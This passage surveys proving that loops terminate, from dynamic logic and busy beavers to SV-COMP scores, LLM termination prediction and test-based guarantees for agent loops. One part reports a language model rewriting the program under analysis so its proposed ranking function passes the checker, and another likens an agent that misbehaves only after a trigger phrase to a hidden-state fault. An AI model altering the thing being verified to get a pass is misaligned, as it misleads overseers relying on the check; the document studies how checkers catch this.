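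Suppose α is a loop whose body contains no further loop. For each n, a first-order formula Cₙ can express that some run makes exactly n passes and ends with B true, because n passes involve a fixed number of assignments and tests. If A → ⟨α⟩B is valid, then no structure makes A true and every Cₙ false. First-order logic is compact, so A contradicts some finite set of the negations ¬Cₙ. Therefore A implies C₀ ∨ C₁ ∨ … ∨ C_N for some N. An algorithm can find this disjunction by searching for N and a first-order proof of the implication.

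The result covers little, because a termination claim is valid in every structure only if a single N bounds the number of passes for all data and all starting states. The loop "while x ≠ 0 do x := x − 1" stops for every whole number x, but it needs x passes, so no single N is large enough for every x. By compactness again, some structure satisfies every first-order truth about the whole numbers and also contains an element larger than every whole number. Counting down from that element never reaches 0. Adding axioms doesn't help, since no set of first-order axioms true of the whole numbers excludes such structures. If we consider only the standard whole numbers, termination for every x is a Π⁰₂ claim, and no algorithm can list exactly the true claims of this kind.

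Harel and colleagues report a similar contrast for the claim that every run stops. For programs with first-order tests, an algorithm can list the valid claims that a program has no infinite computation. But the claim that a program α can't be repeated for ever, which Streett writes ¬Δα, is Π¹₁-complete even for such programs. This is because α may itself contain a loop such as (x := x + 1)*, which can end with x at any value above its starting value. A single execution of α then has infinitely many possible outcomes, so proving that the repetition stops raises the same difficulty as in version B.

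### Three responses

Infinitary rules keep the intended meaning of the logic. Harel and colleagues start with the axioms for assignments and first-order logic and add a rule with one premise for each number of passes through the loop. The resulting system proves every valid formula, but its proofs can be infinite, and no algorithm can decide which finite descriptions of infinite proofs describe correct ones.

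Harel's arithmetical completeness keeps proofs finite by taking every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. It applies only when the data include the whole numbers and can encode finite sequences. A single number can then encode a whole finite run, so "the loop stops after exactly n passes" becomes a statement about numbers, and every formula of dynamic logic has a first-order equivalent. No algorithm can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true, so none can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom. If the Collatz conjecture is true, the system has a proof that the Collatz loop always stops, but that proof may use an arithmetical version of the conjecture as an axiom. In practice, the rules reduce claims about the program to facts about numbers, which the user still has to prove.

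In *A Complete Logic for Reasoning about Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory I*, Andréka, Németi and Sain reject both solutions because neither lets an algorithm check whether a proof is correct. They had found that, under the standard meaning, even very small parts of first-order dynamic logic have no acceptable completeness theorem, so they changed the meaning of time. Their structures contain moments, data values and histories of variables, and a function gives the value of each history at each moment. A run follows the program from each moment to the next. The moments must satisfy whatever axioms one chooses for time, such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction), but they need not be 0, 1, 2 and so on.

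Every formula about programs then translates into ordinary first-order logic with three kinds of objects. The resulting system derives every consequence of every set of premises, using finite proofs that can be checked, and it proves strictly more than the older Floyd-Hoare method. In exchange, Andréka and colleagues give up the guarantee that "stops" means "stops after finitely many steps". In some of their structures, a program stops only at a moment later than every natural number.

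A proof in their system still holds for ordinary runs, because ordinary time is among the structures it covers. But some truths about ordinary runs have no proof in the system. For example, a loop that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic never stops, assuming there is none. If the axioms for time and data are just Peano's, however, the loop does stop in some structures, at a moment later than every ordinary one, so the system can't prove that it runs for ever.

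### Goodstein's loop

A sequence that Goodstein described in 1944 gives the opposite case, a loop that always stops although Peano arithmetic can't prove it. The loop starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. On the first pass, it replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. On the next pass, it writes the result in the same way with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1. The base keeps increasing by 1 on each pass, and the loop stops when the number reaches 0.

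Starting from 3, the values are 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the loop stops after five passes. Starting from 4, they begin 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109, and the loop stops only after 3·2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 3 passes, a number with more than 121 million digits. The values rise throughout the first trillion passes, so anyone watching them would conclude that the loop was getting further from stopping.

An ordinal rank proves that the loop stops. The rank is the value written in the current base, with every occurrence of that base replaced by ω. The starting value 4 = 2² has rank ω^ω, the next value 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 has rank ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 has rank ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't affect the rank, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the rank falls on every pass.

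All these ranks lie below ε₀, the first ordinal above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen had shown that Peano arithmetic can't prove that the order below ε₀ is well-founded, and in 1982 Kirby and Paris showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove by any method that Goodstein's loop stops for every starting number. It can prove this for each starting number separately, since the proof can list every step of the run. Ordinary set theory proves the general claim in a few lines. So the loop has a short finite certificate, but a checker that accepts only proofs in Peano arithmetic has to reject it. Harel's system avoids the problem by taking the missing fact as an axiom.

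### A step count that decides halting

A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A table specifies what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next for each combination of current state and symbol read. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Machines that never halt are excluded.

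Marxen and Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. For decades nobody knew whether another five-state machine runs longer before halting, and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that 47,176,870 is the maximum, written S(5). The proof, checked by the proof assistant Coq, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

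The halting machines were easy to settle by running them. For the others, contributors wrote deciders, programs that each try to settle a whole family of machines. Some machines fall into a simple loop, which a decider can detect. Almost all the deciders work by finding a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is closed, meaning that no step leads out of it. Such a set is an invariant, as in the induction rule. All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no step-by-step simulation could ever reach the pattern. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

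S(5), the largest number of steps a five-state machine can take from a blank tape before halting, is 47,176,870. Anyone can therefore decide whether a five-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for that many steps, which takes a modern computer very little time. If the machine is still running, it will never halt. This finite test can establish that a run is infinite only because of an earlier proof about all five-state machines.

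This can't work for every n. If an algorithm could compute, for every n, a number f(n) at least as large as S(n), we could decide whether any n-state machine halts by running it for f(n) steps, and no algorithm can decide this. (Starting on a blank tape doesn't limit the argument, since extra states can write any input first.) S therefore outgrows every computable function. Likewise, no algorithm can take the length of an arbitrary program and return a number of steps after which we can conclude that the program will never stop.

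Standard axiom systems eventually fail to prove individual values of S as well. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the set theory ZF. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF can't prove this, so it can't prove the value of S(748) either. The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a 372-state machine that never halts, although Peano arithmetic can't prove that it never halts.

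### Six states

Nobody knows S(6). The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026 if equivalent machines are counted once, or 1,303 if they are counted separately. An informal count stands at 998. Contributors have run all of the machines for 10¹³ steps.

Simulation is unlikely to settle the matter. The notation 10↑↑k means a tower of k tens, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. The record holder since June 2025 halts after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps. Such numbers are physically impossible to write out in standard notation (Quanta Magazine, *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, 2025). People know this machine halts because they found rules that describe enormous numbers of its steps at once.

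The best-known obstacle is a machine called Antihydra. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts if at any point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will never happen. Blanchard and colleagues use a probabilistic model to estimate the chance that it ever halts at about 4.84 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵. But the sequence isn't random, and they warn that poor models of this kind have assigned probability 1 to a machine halting when it provably doesn't. Proving that Antihydra never halts looks about as hard as proving the Collatz conjecture, and they predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

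An exact description of a machine's behaviour may not settle whether it halts. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), work by Google DeepMind and Cambridge University used a system based on the language model Gemini to find arithmetical rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis. The system also proved the rules in the proof assistant Lean. The rules cover many steps at a time, but whether the 11 machines halt remains open.

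### Undecidability and the single loop

None of these theorems implies that a given agent's loop has no termination proof. The halting theorem shows that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. For any one program with a fixed input and no random choices, either the algorithm that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever" is correct. Whether we can prove which one is correct depends on the program.

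Halting questions that have long been open can also be settled. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. If the proof is correct, the machine never halts. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any human to read in full, but the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the result.

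A loop can also be easy to verify even when its termination question belongs to a hard class. Version B's environment has infinitely many possible responses, which puts the question in the Π¹₁ class, but a pair of numbers was enough to prove that the loop stops.

Mathematicians have to study six-state machines as given, but an agent's builders can choose its loop. An agent with a shell could start a simulation of Antihydra in the middle of a pass, and whether that pass ever finishes would then be an open problem in mathematics. If the surrounding program enforces a time limit on tool calls, the pass finishes anyway.

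## Programs that search for termination proofs, and language models that predict them

A termination analyser is a program that searches for a proof that another program stops. No analyser can settle every case, so there are three possible answers: "terminates", "does not terminate" and "unknown". "Terminates" means that every run stops, whatever the inputs (universal termination). "Does not terminate" means that at least one choice of inputs leads to an endless run. Each of these two answers has its own kind of certificate, and an analyser typically looks for both until it finds one or runs out of time. "Unknown" means that the search found neither certificate, which is not evidence about whether the program terminates.

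### Covering a loop piece by piece

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop as an example:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x − y
    y = y + 1
```

The variables x and y are integers of any size. If x starts at 1 and y at −3, x takes the values 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1 and −3, and the loop stops after eight passes.

Many analysers fix a template for the ranking function, such as ax + by + c, and have a solver search for suitable a, b and c. Li and colleagues prove that none exist for this loop. One pass lowers ax + by + c by ay − b, which must be positive whenever the guard is true. If a is not 0, some y makes ay − b negative. If a is 0, then b must be negative, so by + c drops below zero for large y while x may still be positive.

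The pair (max(1 − y, 0), x) does work in lexicographic order, because the first number falls until y reaches 1 and x falls on every pass after that. But to find it, an analyser has to try pairs and get their order right. In *Transition Invariants*, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2004) showed that it can instead collect simple ranks one at a time and never combine them into a single order. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko built this method into Terminator, a tool they presented in 2006 and tried on Windows device drivers. On the loop above, with (x, y) for a state, the search could go like this:

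1. Propose a rank for one path. The pass from (5, 1) to (4, 2) lowers x, so the first condition is "x starts positive and ends lower".
2. Look for a path that this condition misses. The pass from (5, −1) to (6, 0) raises x.
3. Add a rank for the missed path. On that pass, y rises from −1 to 0. The second condition is "y starts at 0 or below and ends higher".
4. Check every stretch of one or more passes in a row. Let y₀ be the value of y at the start of a stretch. Every pass raises y, so if y₀ ≤ 0, the second condition holds for the whole stretch. If y₀ ≥ 1, then y stays positive and every pass lowers x, so the first condition holds.

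Every stretch meets at least one of the two conditions, so the loop always stops. There are infinitely many stretches to check, but the induction rule covers them all because "y is above y₀" and "if y₀ ≥ 1, x is below its starting value" remain true after each further pass.

Checking single passes isn't enough to prove termination. Consider a loop that runs while x and y are both positive and on each pass moves 1 from x to y or from y to x, as the environment chooses. Every pass lowers x or y, but two passes can lead from (2, 2) to (1, 3) and back, which together lower neither number, so the loop can run forever.

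Checking all stretches is enough because of Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics. Suppose a loop passed the check but had an infinite run. Label each pair of moments in the run with a condition that holds for the stretch between them. There are only finitely many labels, so by Ramsey's theorem some infinite set of moments has the same label on every pair. If that label is the condition on x, then x falls from each of these moments to the next forever while staying positive, which is impossible. The same argument rules out the condition on y.

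Terminator leaves the check to a safety checker, which looks for a run that violates an assertion. Terminator adds variables to the program being analyzed that can save a copy of its state at the start of any one pass. It also adds an assertion, at the start of every later pass, that one of the conditions holds between the saved state and the current one. If the checker finds a violation, the run it returns contains a missed stretch, and Terminator looks for a rank that falls along it. This process can repeat indefinitely, or fail because no rank of the permitted form exists, and the result is then "unknown".

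### The certificate for an endless run

*Proving Non-Termination* (2008), by Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, describes a method that proves a loop can run for ever by finding a recurrent set of states. The program can reach at least one state in this set, the guard is true in every one, and the body can lead from each to a state in the set. For the loop that moves 1 between x and y, the states (2, 2) and (1, 3) form a recurrent set. The reasoning is the same as in Streett's axiom for endless repetition, with A describing the set.

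Some passes may lead out of a recurrent set, as long as at least one possible pass from each state stays inside. The set may also be infinite. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that takes any whole number x and keeps adding 2 while x is even. The even numbers are a recurrent set, although no run visits the same number twice. An odd input stops the program at once, but the correct answer is still "does not terminate".

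### How well the tools do

The Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests analysers every year on programs whose correct answers the organisers already know. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the rules. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. It earns 2 points for a correct "terminates" and 1 point for a correct "does not terminate". It loses 32 points for a wrong "terminates" and 16 for a wrong "does not terminate", and scores 0 for "unknown".

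With these penalties, a guess of either "terminates" or "does not terminate" has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds 16/17, or about 94%.

A tool that reports "does not terminate" must also supply a witness, which is a graph of program states and transitions that contains a cycle. The tool earns its point only if a separate program, called a validator, confirms the witness. Under the 2026 rules, tools could submit witnesses for "terminates" only as a demonstration that didn't affect the score, because few validators can handle them. A "terminates" answer therefore scores if it matches the expected answer, whether or not anyone has checked a proof.

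SV-COMP (2026) lists these scores for the three best tools in the termination category:

| Programs | Number | Maximum | PROTON | UAutomizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level arithmetic | 34 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 8 |
| Control flow | 281 | 501 | 441 | 393 | 400 |
| Heap memory | 201 | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Other | 1,630 | 2,544 | 2,184 | 1,910 | 1,287 |
| Whole category, weighted | 2,146 | 3,734 | 3,368 | 2,616 | 2,077 |

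The scoring weights the four groups equally, so a point on bit-level arithmetic counts about 48 times as much as a point in the largest group. One wrong "terminates" answer among the 34 bit-level arithmetic programs would lower the overall score by about 505 points.

PROTON's lead also depends on the kind of code. The competition scores termination of larger software separately. On 215 programs from Linux device drivers, UAutomizer got 201 of 257 possible points and PROTON got 37. On 32 programs that use a hash table library, PROTON got 54 of 64 points and UAutomizer got none.

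UAutomizer repeatedly looks for cycles in the program that its proof doesn't yet cover, much like the search above. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON searches for recurring loop states and otherwise relies on "high-confidence termination checks" from another tool. Those checks may be enough to win the category, but they don't prove that a program terminates.

### Asking a language model for the answer

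Sultan and colleagues gave language models all 2,328 valid C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About 66% of them terminate. The average program is about 6,000 tokens long and the longest nearly 97,000. The prompt explained the task, gave two examples and warned that a wrong "terminates" would lose the most points. Each model answered twenty times per program. If it answered "does not terminate", it also had to supply a witness, which UAutomizer then validated.

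They scored the models in two ways. The first used one answer per program, picked at random. The second drew ten of the twenty answers and ignored any "unknown" among them. If the remaining answers agreed, their shared answer counted as the model's answer, and otherwise the model's answer was "unknown".

| | One answer | Vote of ten | Correct "does not terminate" answers with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
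| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

The maximum score was 4,079 points. In the 2025 competition, PROTON had scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with voting would have come second and third. The comparison is rough, because the models ran under different conditions and produced ten answers for each vote. But the models might have scored somewhat higher in the actual contest, because it accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one.

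Voting helps because it turns many wrong answers into "unknown". Qwen3-32B gained 2,670 points this way, but gave no answer for 23% of the programs. GPT-5 gained only 309 because its answers rarely differed.

GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs with several threads, where it failed on 15% of the tasks, mostly by reporting endless runs that don't exist. It was almost always right on simple loops, arrays and recursion. All the models did worse on longer programs.

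A model can come second even if it fails to justify most of its "does not terminate" answers, because most of the points are for "terminates" answers. Before weighting, correct "terminates" answers are worth about 3,050 points in total, and correct "does not terminate" answers about 800. Roughly four fifths of the points are therefore available without any proof, since the prompt required only the verdict "true" for a program that terminates.

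### Why a correct label is not a certificate

Anyone can check a ranking function or a recurrent set without trusting whoever proposed it. When a model gives only a label, the only support for it is the model's record on other programs. That record is good evidence about programs like those in the competition, but it can't be used to tell whether the model is wrong about a particular one. Ten matching votes are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from the same model and may share the same mistake. UAutomizer's "terminates" may also earn points without a validated witness, but the tool has constructed a proof internally, so an error requires a bug in the tool or a false assumption about the program.

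Most of the invalid witnesses were well-formed graphs that UAutomizer could not confirm as a possible infinite run. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in about 5% of cases.

The competition's programs and expected answers are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues consider memorisation unlikely, partly because correct labels often came with invalid witnesses. This is weak evidence, since a model that had memorised the labels would show the same pattern. They also report that renaming functions and variables didn't lower the scores on a related benchmark, and that the models could describe endless runs in a format that is not available online, which is somewhat better evidence.

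In that format, the model writes a condition on the inputs that is true exactly when the program runs forever. For the program that adds 2 to an even number, the condition is "x is even". Sultan and colleagues tested this on 40 short programs and used a solver to compare the model's condition with one written by a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% right on a single attempt, against 80% for witness graphs on the same programs. On 40 programs that involve products and squares, it got 77% right. These conditions are easier to read than graphs, but the solver compared them with the person's answer, not with the program. To turn a condition into a certificate, someone would still have to show that every input it describes leads into a recurrent set.

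### Letting the model propose and a checker decide

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. Li and colleagues tested later models in a different role, where a wrong guess only wastes time. Their system, RAINFALL, asks a language model for a ranking function and uses UAutomizer to check it. The model receives the program with four marked gaps, which it must fill with code that declares variables for the rank, saves the old rank before each pass, computes the new rank afterwards and asserts that the rank has decreased as required. If a check fails, RAINFALL sends the reason back to the model and asks again, up to five times.

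Li and colleagues illustrate the checks with three faulty proposals for the loop that subtracts y from x:

- The model offers x as the rank, but it has also changed "x = x − y" to "x = x − 1". The rank is correct for the altered program. RAINFALL compares the code with the original and rejects it.
- The model offers −y as the rank until it turns negative, and x from then on. This is a valid idea, but the assertions never require x to fall, so a loop that runs for ever could satisfy them too. RAINFALL rejects the assertions as incomplete.
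- The model offers −y and then x − 2, with complete assertions. UAutomizer finds that at x = 1 and y = 1 both ranks are already negative although the loop still has a pass to make. Given this counterexample, the model replaces x − 2 with x, and UAutomizer proves that all the assertions hold.

The first two checks matter as much as the proof itself, because a checker that only tested the assertions would accept a true statement about the wrong program, or a true statement too weak to imply termination. On 170 programs, RAINFALL caught 3 altered programs, 16 incomplete proposals and 5 false or unproved ones.

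The full test used 358 terminating C programs, each with a single loop. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of them, 302 on the first attempt. UAutomizer alone proved 283, but it could often confirm a proof that a model generated for a program it couldn't prove by itself. It had run out of memory searching for a proof for one program whose ranking function was just N − x + 4 − 4z. PROTON 2.1, the winning version of 2026, solved 311, and RAINFALL and PROTON together solved 346.

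RAINFALL solved 163 of the 170 programs with GPT-5.5, 161 with DeepSeek, 160 with Claude Opus 4.7, 156 with MiniMax and 138 with Qwen-Plus. DeepSeek cost about 1.5 cents per program and Claude nearly 29 cents.

These benchmarks are public too, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen them. A remembered ranking function that passes the checks is as good a proof as a new one, but memorisation would make the success rate a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar programs. The test also does not account for integer overflow, and it includes no endless loops, for which RAINFALL could at best return "unknown".

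Earlier systems divide the work in similar ways. LOOPY (2024) uses a model to propose loop invariants as well as ranking functions, and checks them with the program Frama-C. It solved 314 of the 358 programs in this test. LIFT (2026) uses a model to propose an upper bound on the number of passes, because a bound can be far too high and still be correct, while a small error can invalidate a ranking function. It solved 140 of the 170 programs that could be compared. PROTON 2.1 includes a small model trained to propose ranking functions, but that model by itself solved only 15 of the 358 programs, all of which PROTON could already solve without it.

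The checker caused some of the remaining failures. RAINFALL missed nine of the 170 programs. In five of those, the loops involved remainders or multiplication, and UAutomizer could not verify DeepSeek's proposed ranking functions within a minute. Given ten minutes, it confirmed three.

### What an agent's loop would require

An analyser for C programs has no description of what a call to a language model does. The simplest description is that the call can return anything. The competition already has a notation for arbitrary numbers. Beyer and Strejček report that the 2026 edition added a function that fills a block of memory with arbitrary content, which would suit a model's reply.

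Under this description, the states that satisfy the usual guard, "the last response contains a tool call", form a recurrent set, because the next response may contain a tool call too. The analyser would correctly answer "does not terminate" for any loop with this guard and no further limit. This set would prove that the code permits an endless run, but not that the model would ever write the replies needed for one.

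The support agent with the guard "the queue is not empty" is a better candidate. An analyser that can count the tickets in the queue could find the proof for version A. In version B, a ticket may open others of lower severity, and RAINFALL's lexicographic ranks would be enough if the code fixes a highest severity.

The analyser must account for an agent's tools as well as arbitrary replies, because tools can also change the agent's state. It needs a contract for each tool that specifies whether the call always returns and what it may alter. If a shell command may alter anything, it may refill the queue, so the number of tickets no longer works as a rank.

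All the termination tasks in SV-COMP are C programs, whereas agents are often written in Python or TypeScript. Sultan and colleagues note that the competition's tools typically target small, self-contained programs. But they also cite Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024), who looked for endless runs in repositories with millions of lines of code, so size alone need not rule out searching for recurrent sets.

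For a loop with the usual guard, assuming that the model eventually replies without a tool call is the same as assuming that the loop terminates. An analyser given that assumption could easily answer "terminates", but no analyser in the competition could check the assumption against a network's weights. If the surrounding program enforces an assumption, as it does with version B's rule on severities, the analyser can read it in the code and use it in the proof.

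## What a finite set of test runs establishes

An analyser must make assumptions about what the model and tools may return. A test needs no such assumptions because it runs the real agent with the real model and tools, but it covers only the runs performed.

### What one run proves

Suppose the support agent starts with 12 tickets and stops after 15 passes. The log proves that the loop stops from that starting state if the model and the tools respond as they did in this run. It doesn't show whether the loop would stop if they responded differently. A tester can make the agent deterministic by replaying recorded responses. One run is then enough to prove that the loop stops, but only for that starting state and those responses.

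Suppose instead that the tester ends the run after 100 passes. She learns that this run makes at least 100 passes. It might have stopped on the next pass, a million passes later, or never, and cutting it off at a higher limit would leave the same three possibilities.

A finite run can refute universal termination in one situation, when the agent's complete state repeats after one or more passes. The states from one occurrence to the next then form a recurrent set, so an endless run is possible. But the complete state includes the message history, which most agents extend on every pass. Such an agent is in a new state each time, even if it makes the same useless search forty times.

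To get from tested runs to all runs, a tester needs an assumption that connects them. Researchers have found several that work.

### Searching every run up to a certain depth

A model checker treats a program as a system of states and transitions, and checks whether a property holds on every path through it. Bounded model checking looks only at paths up to some depth k. It encodes whether a path of at most k steps can violate the property as a logical formula and passes it to a solver. Any solution describes a failing run. If there is no solution, no response of the environment can cause a failure within k steps, which is far more than k steps of testing could establish. Longer runs could still fail. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* notes that, in its basic form, the method only finds counterexamples.

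Bounded model checking, which searches for counterexamples of length at most k, becomes a method of proof if k is large enough. For every finite model and every property in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how a run unfolds, there is a length such that the property holds if no counterexample of that length or less exists. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues call this length the completeness threshold in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*.

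If an agent has N possible states, checking every possible run to a depth of N passes is enough to settle whether the agent always terminates. A run that makes N passes must visit some state twice, so it could repeat the steps between those visits forever, as in the small-model argument for PDL. Every run therefore stops if and only if no run can make N passes.

A much smaller depth may be enough. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) gives two candidates for simple properties. The diameter is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two states, and the recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that visits no state twice. For example, an agent might have 1,000 states numbered 0 to 999, move on each pass to any lower number, and stop at 0. A search to depth 1 is enough to check whether it can enter a forbidden state, because it can reach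 every lower state in one pass. But its longest run takes 999 passes, so proving that it always stops requires ruling out runs of 1,000 passes.

All this assumes that the number of states is finite and that someone knows a threshold small enough to reach. According to *Linear Encodings*, the obvious upper bound is exponential in the number of bits needed to store a state. With 30 bits, it is above a billion.

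Thresholds can also limit the data sizes that need checking. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) discusses checking a program with two sizes, s and n, for invalid memory accesses. An analysis of the comparisons that involve s shows that a proof for s = 2 covers every s. No such result is available for n, so the overall guarantee still covers only bounded values of n, but the verifier can use the time saved on s to check larger ones.

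### Test suites that are complete for small machines

Model checking requires a description of the program, so a tester who can only send inputs and look at outputs needs another approach. Vasilevskii and, independently, Chow (1978) developed one for finite state machines, in which the current state and the input determine both the output and the next state.

The tester has a specification M, which is a finite-state machine with n states, and assumes that the implementation is also a finite-state machine, with at most m states. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) formally defines a test suite as m-complete if every machine with at most m states whose behaviour differs from M's fails at least one test. An implementation that passes the suite therefore agrees with M on input sequences of any length, so it always reaches "done" if M does.

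The W-method builds such a suite as follows, where k = m − n is the number of extra states the implementation may have:

1. For each state of M, choose an input sequence that leads there from the start.
2. After it, try every sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs.
3. After each of these, apply a set of sequences whose outputs tell M's states apart, to check that the implementation has arrived in the right one.

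*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) notes that the size of such a suite is polynomial in the size of M for a fixed k, and that researchers had seen its exponential growth in k by 1964. A combination lock shows why this growth is unavoidable. Suppose the specification is "output *locked* after every digit", which needs only one state. A faulty machine with six states can count correct digits and output "open" after six in a row. To rule out every such machine, the suite has to try all million six-digit codes, or ten million codes if the machine can have a seventh state. An agent that behaves well until it reads one particular phrase has the same kind of fault.

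This result depends on the bound m, which black-box testing can't confirm. For any finite test suite, some larger machine passes every test but still has a fault. For example, it could count its inputs and behave incorrectly only after receiving more than the longest test contains. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) points out that there are in general no complete suites without a restriction on the machines.

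A suite is also complete only for a particular claim. In an example from *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021), the specification and the implementation each have three states. Four tests prove that the implementation meets a stated requirement, but a fifth shows that it doesn't behave exactly like the specification. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) describes classes of systems for which the W-method and two related methods can produce incomplete suites unless they use a stricter criterion for telling two states apart.

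### Fifty runs that cover every queue

A result from planning research comes closer to an agent loop. A plan with a loop, such as "chop until the tree is down", should work for trees of any thickness. Levesque (2005), in *Planning with Loops*, separated the search for such plans from their verification, which raised the question of how many cases a verifier has to check. Hu and Levesque (2011), in *A Correctness Result for Reasoning About One-Dimensional Planning Problems*, proved that checking finitely many cases is enough for one class of problems.

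Hu and De Giacomo's *Generalized Planning* gives a simplified version with an explicit bound. The environment's state is a count of objects left to handle and b true-or-false properties. The plan is a program with l internal states. If it works for every number of objects from 0 to l·2ᵇ + 1, it works for every number.

In version A of the support agent, handling a ticket only removes it. Suppose we replace the language model in this version with a fixed program that has three internal states (l = 3), and the environment has four true-or-false properties (b = 4). Then l·2ᵇ + 1 = 49, so fifty successful test runs, one for each queue length from 0 to 49, prove that the program empties every queue.

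The proof again relies on repetition:

- In the run with 49 tickets, note the program's internal state and the four properties at the start and each time the number of tickets drops, until one is left. That makes 49 notes.
- There are only 3 × 16 = 48 possible notes, so two of them are the same. Say that v tickets went between them.
- The program can't tell one positive number of tickets from another. With a longer queue it therefore does exactly the same things, and it reaches the same two moments.
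- From the second moment on, the run is identical to a run that started with v fewer tickets. So if the program works for the shorter queue, it works for the longer one. Repeating this step leads back to a queue that the tester has tried.

A program can't pass all the required tests by handling 60 tickets correctly and then failing. It would have to count to 60, which takes more internal states, and the number of required tests would rise with the number of states.

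This argument holds only if the environment is deterministic, the program has a fixed number of internal states, the number of tickets never changes by more than one at a time, and the program sees only whether any tickets are left. Version B violates the third condition because handling a ticket can open new ones. A language-model agent that reads "37 tickets remaining" violates the fourth.

Outside this class, testing a looping plan on sample starting states gives no guarantee for other starting states. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF* about an earlier method, which solves a finite sample of starting states and generalises the solutions into a program with loops. One such program puts block x on block y when each is buried in its own tower, by removing everything above y, then everything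 above x, and then moving x. Fang and colleagues check these programs by proof instead, translating each into formulas in which a new variable stands for the number of passes a loop makes. They identify a class of programs for which an algorithm can decide whether the formulas imply that the program is correct, a question that is undecidable in general.

### A finite agent with too many states

A language-model agent can have only finitely many different contexts, because its context length is limited and its vocabulary is finite. If its tools add no state of their own, a completeness threshold must exist.

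With a context of 200,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible contexts is about

100,000²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰,

which is a one followed by a million zeros. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A threshold based on this count is useless, and so is a complete test suite that sets m to it. A useful limit would have to come from knowledge about the particular loop, just as the step limit for five-state Turing machines came from a proof about those machines.

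A bound on the number of passes is sometimes easy to find. If every pass adds at least one token to the history, and the program stops once the history reaches 200,000 tokens, the loop makes at most 200,000 passes. The room left in the context is a ranking function, and we can tell that it falls on every pass without running a test. An agent that summarises old messages to make room has no such limit.

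### Three hundred clean runs

Without a threshold, tests can still support a claim about probability. Suppose 300 independent runs all finish within 100 passes, and let p be the chance that a run takes longer. The chance that all 300 finish within 100 passes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. So if p were 1% or more, this result would occur less than 5% of the time, and the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%.

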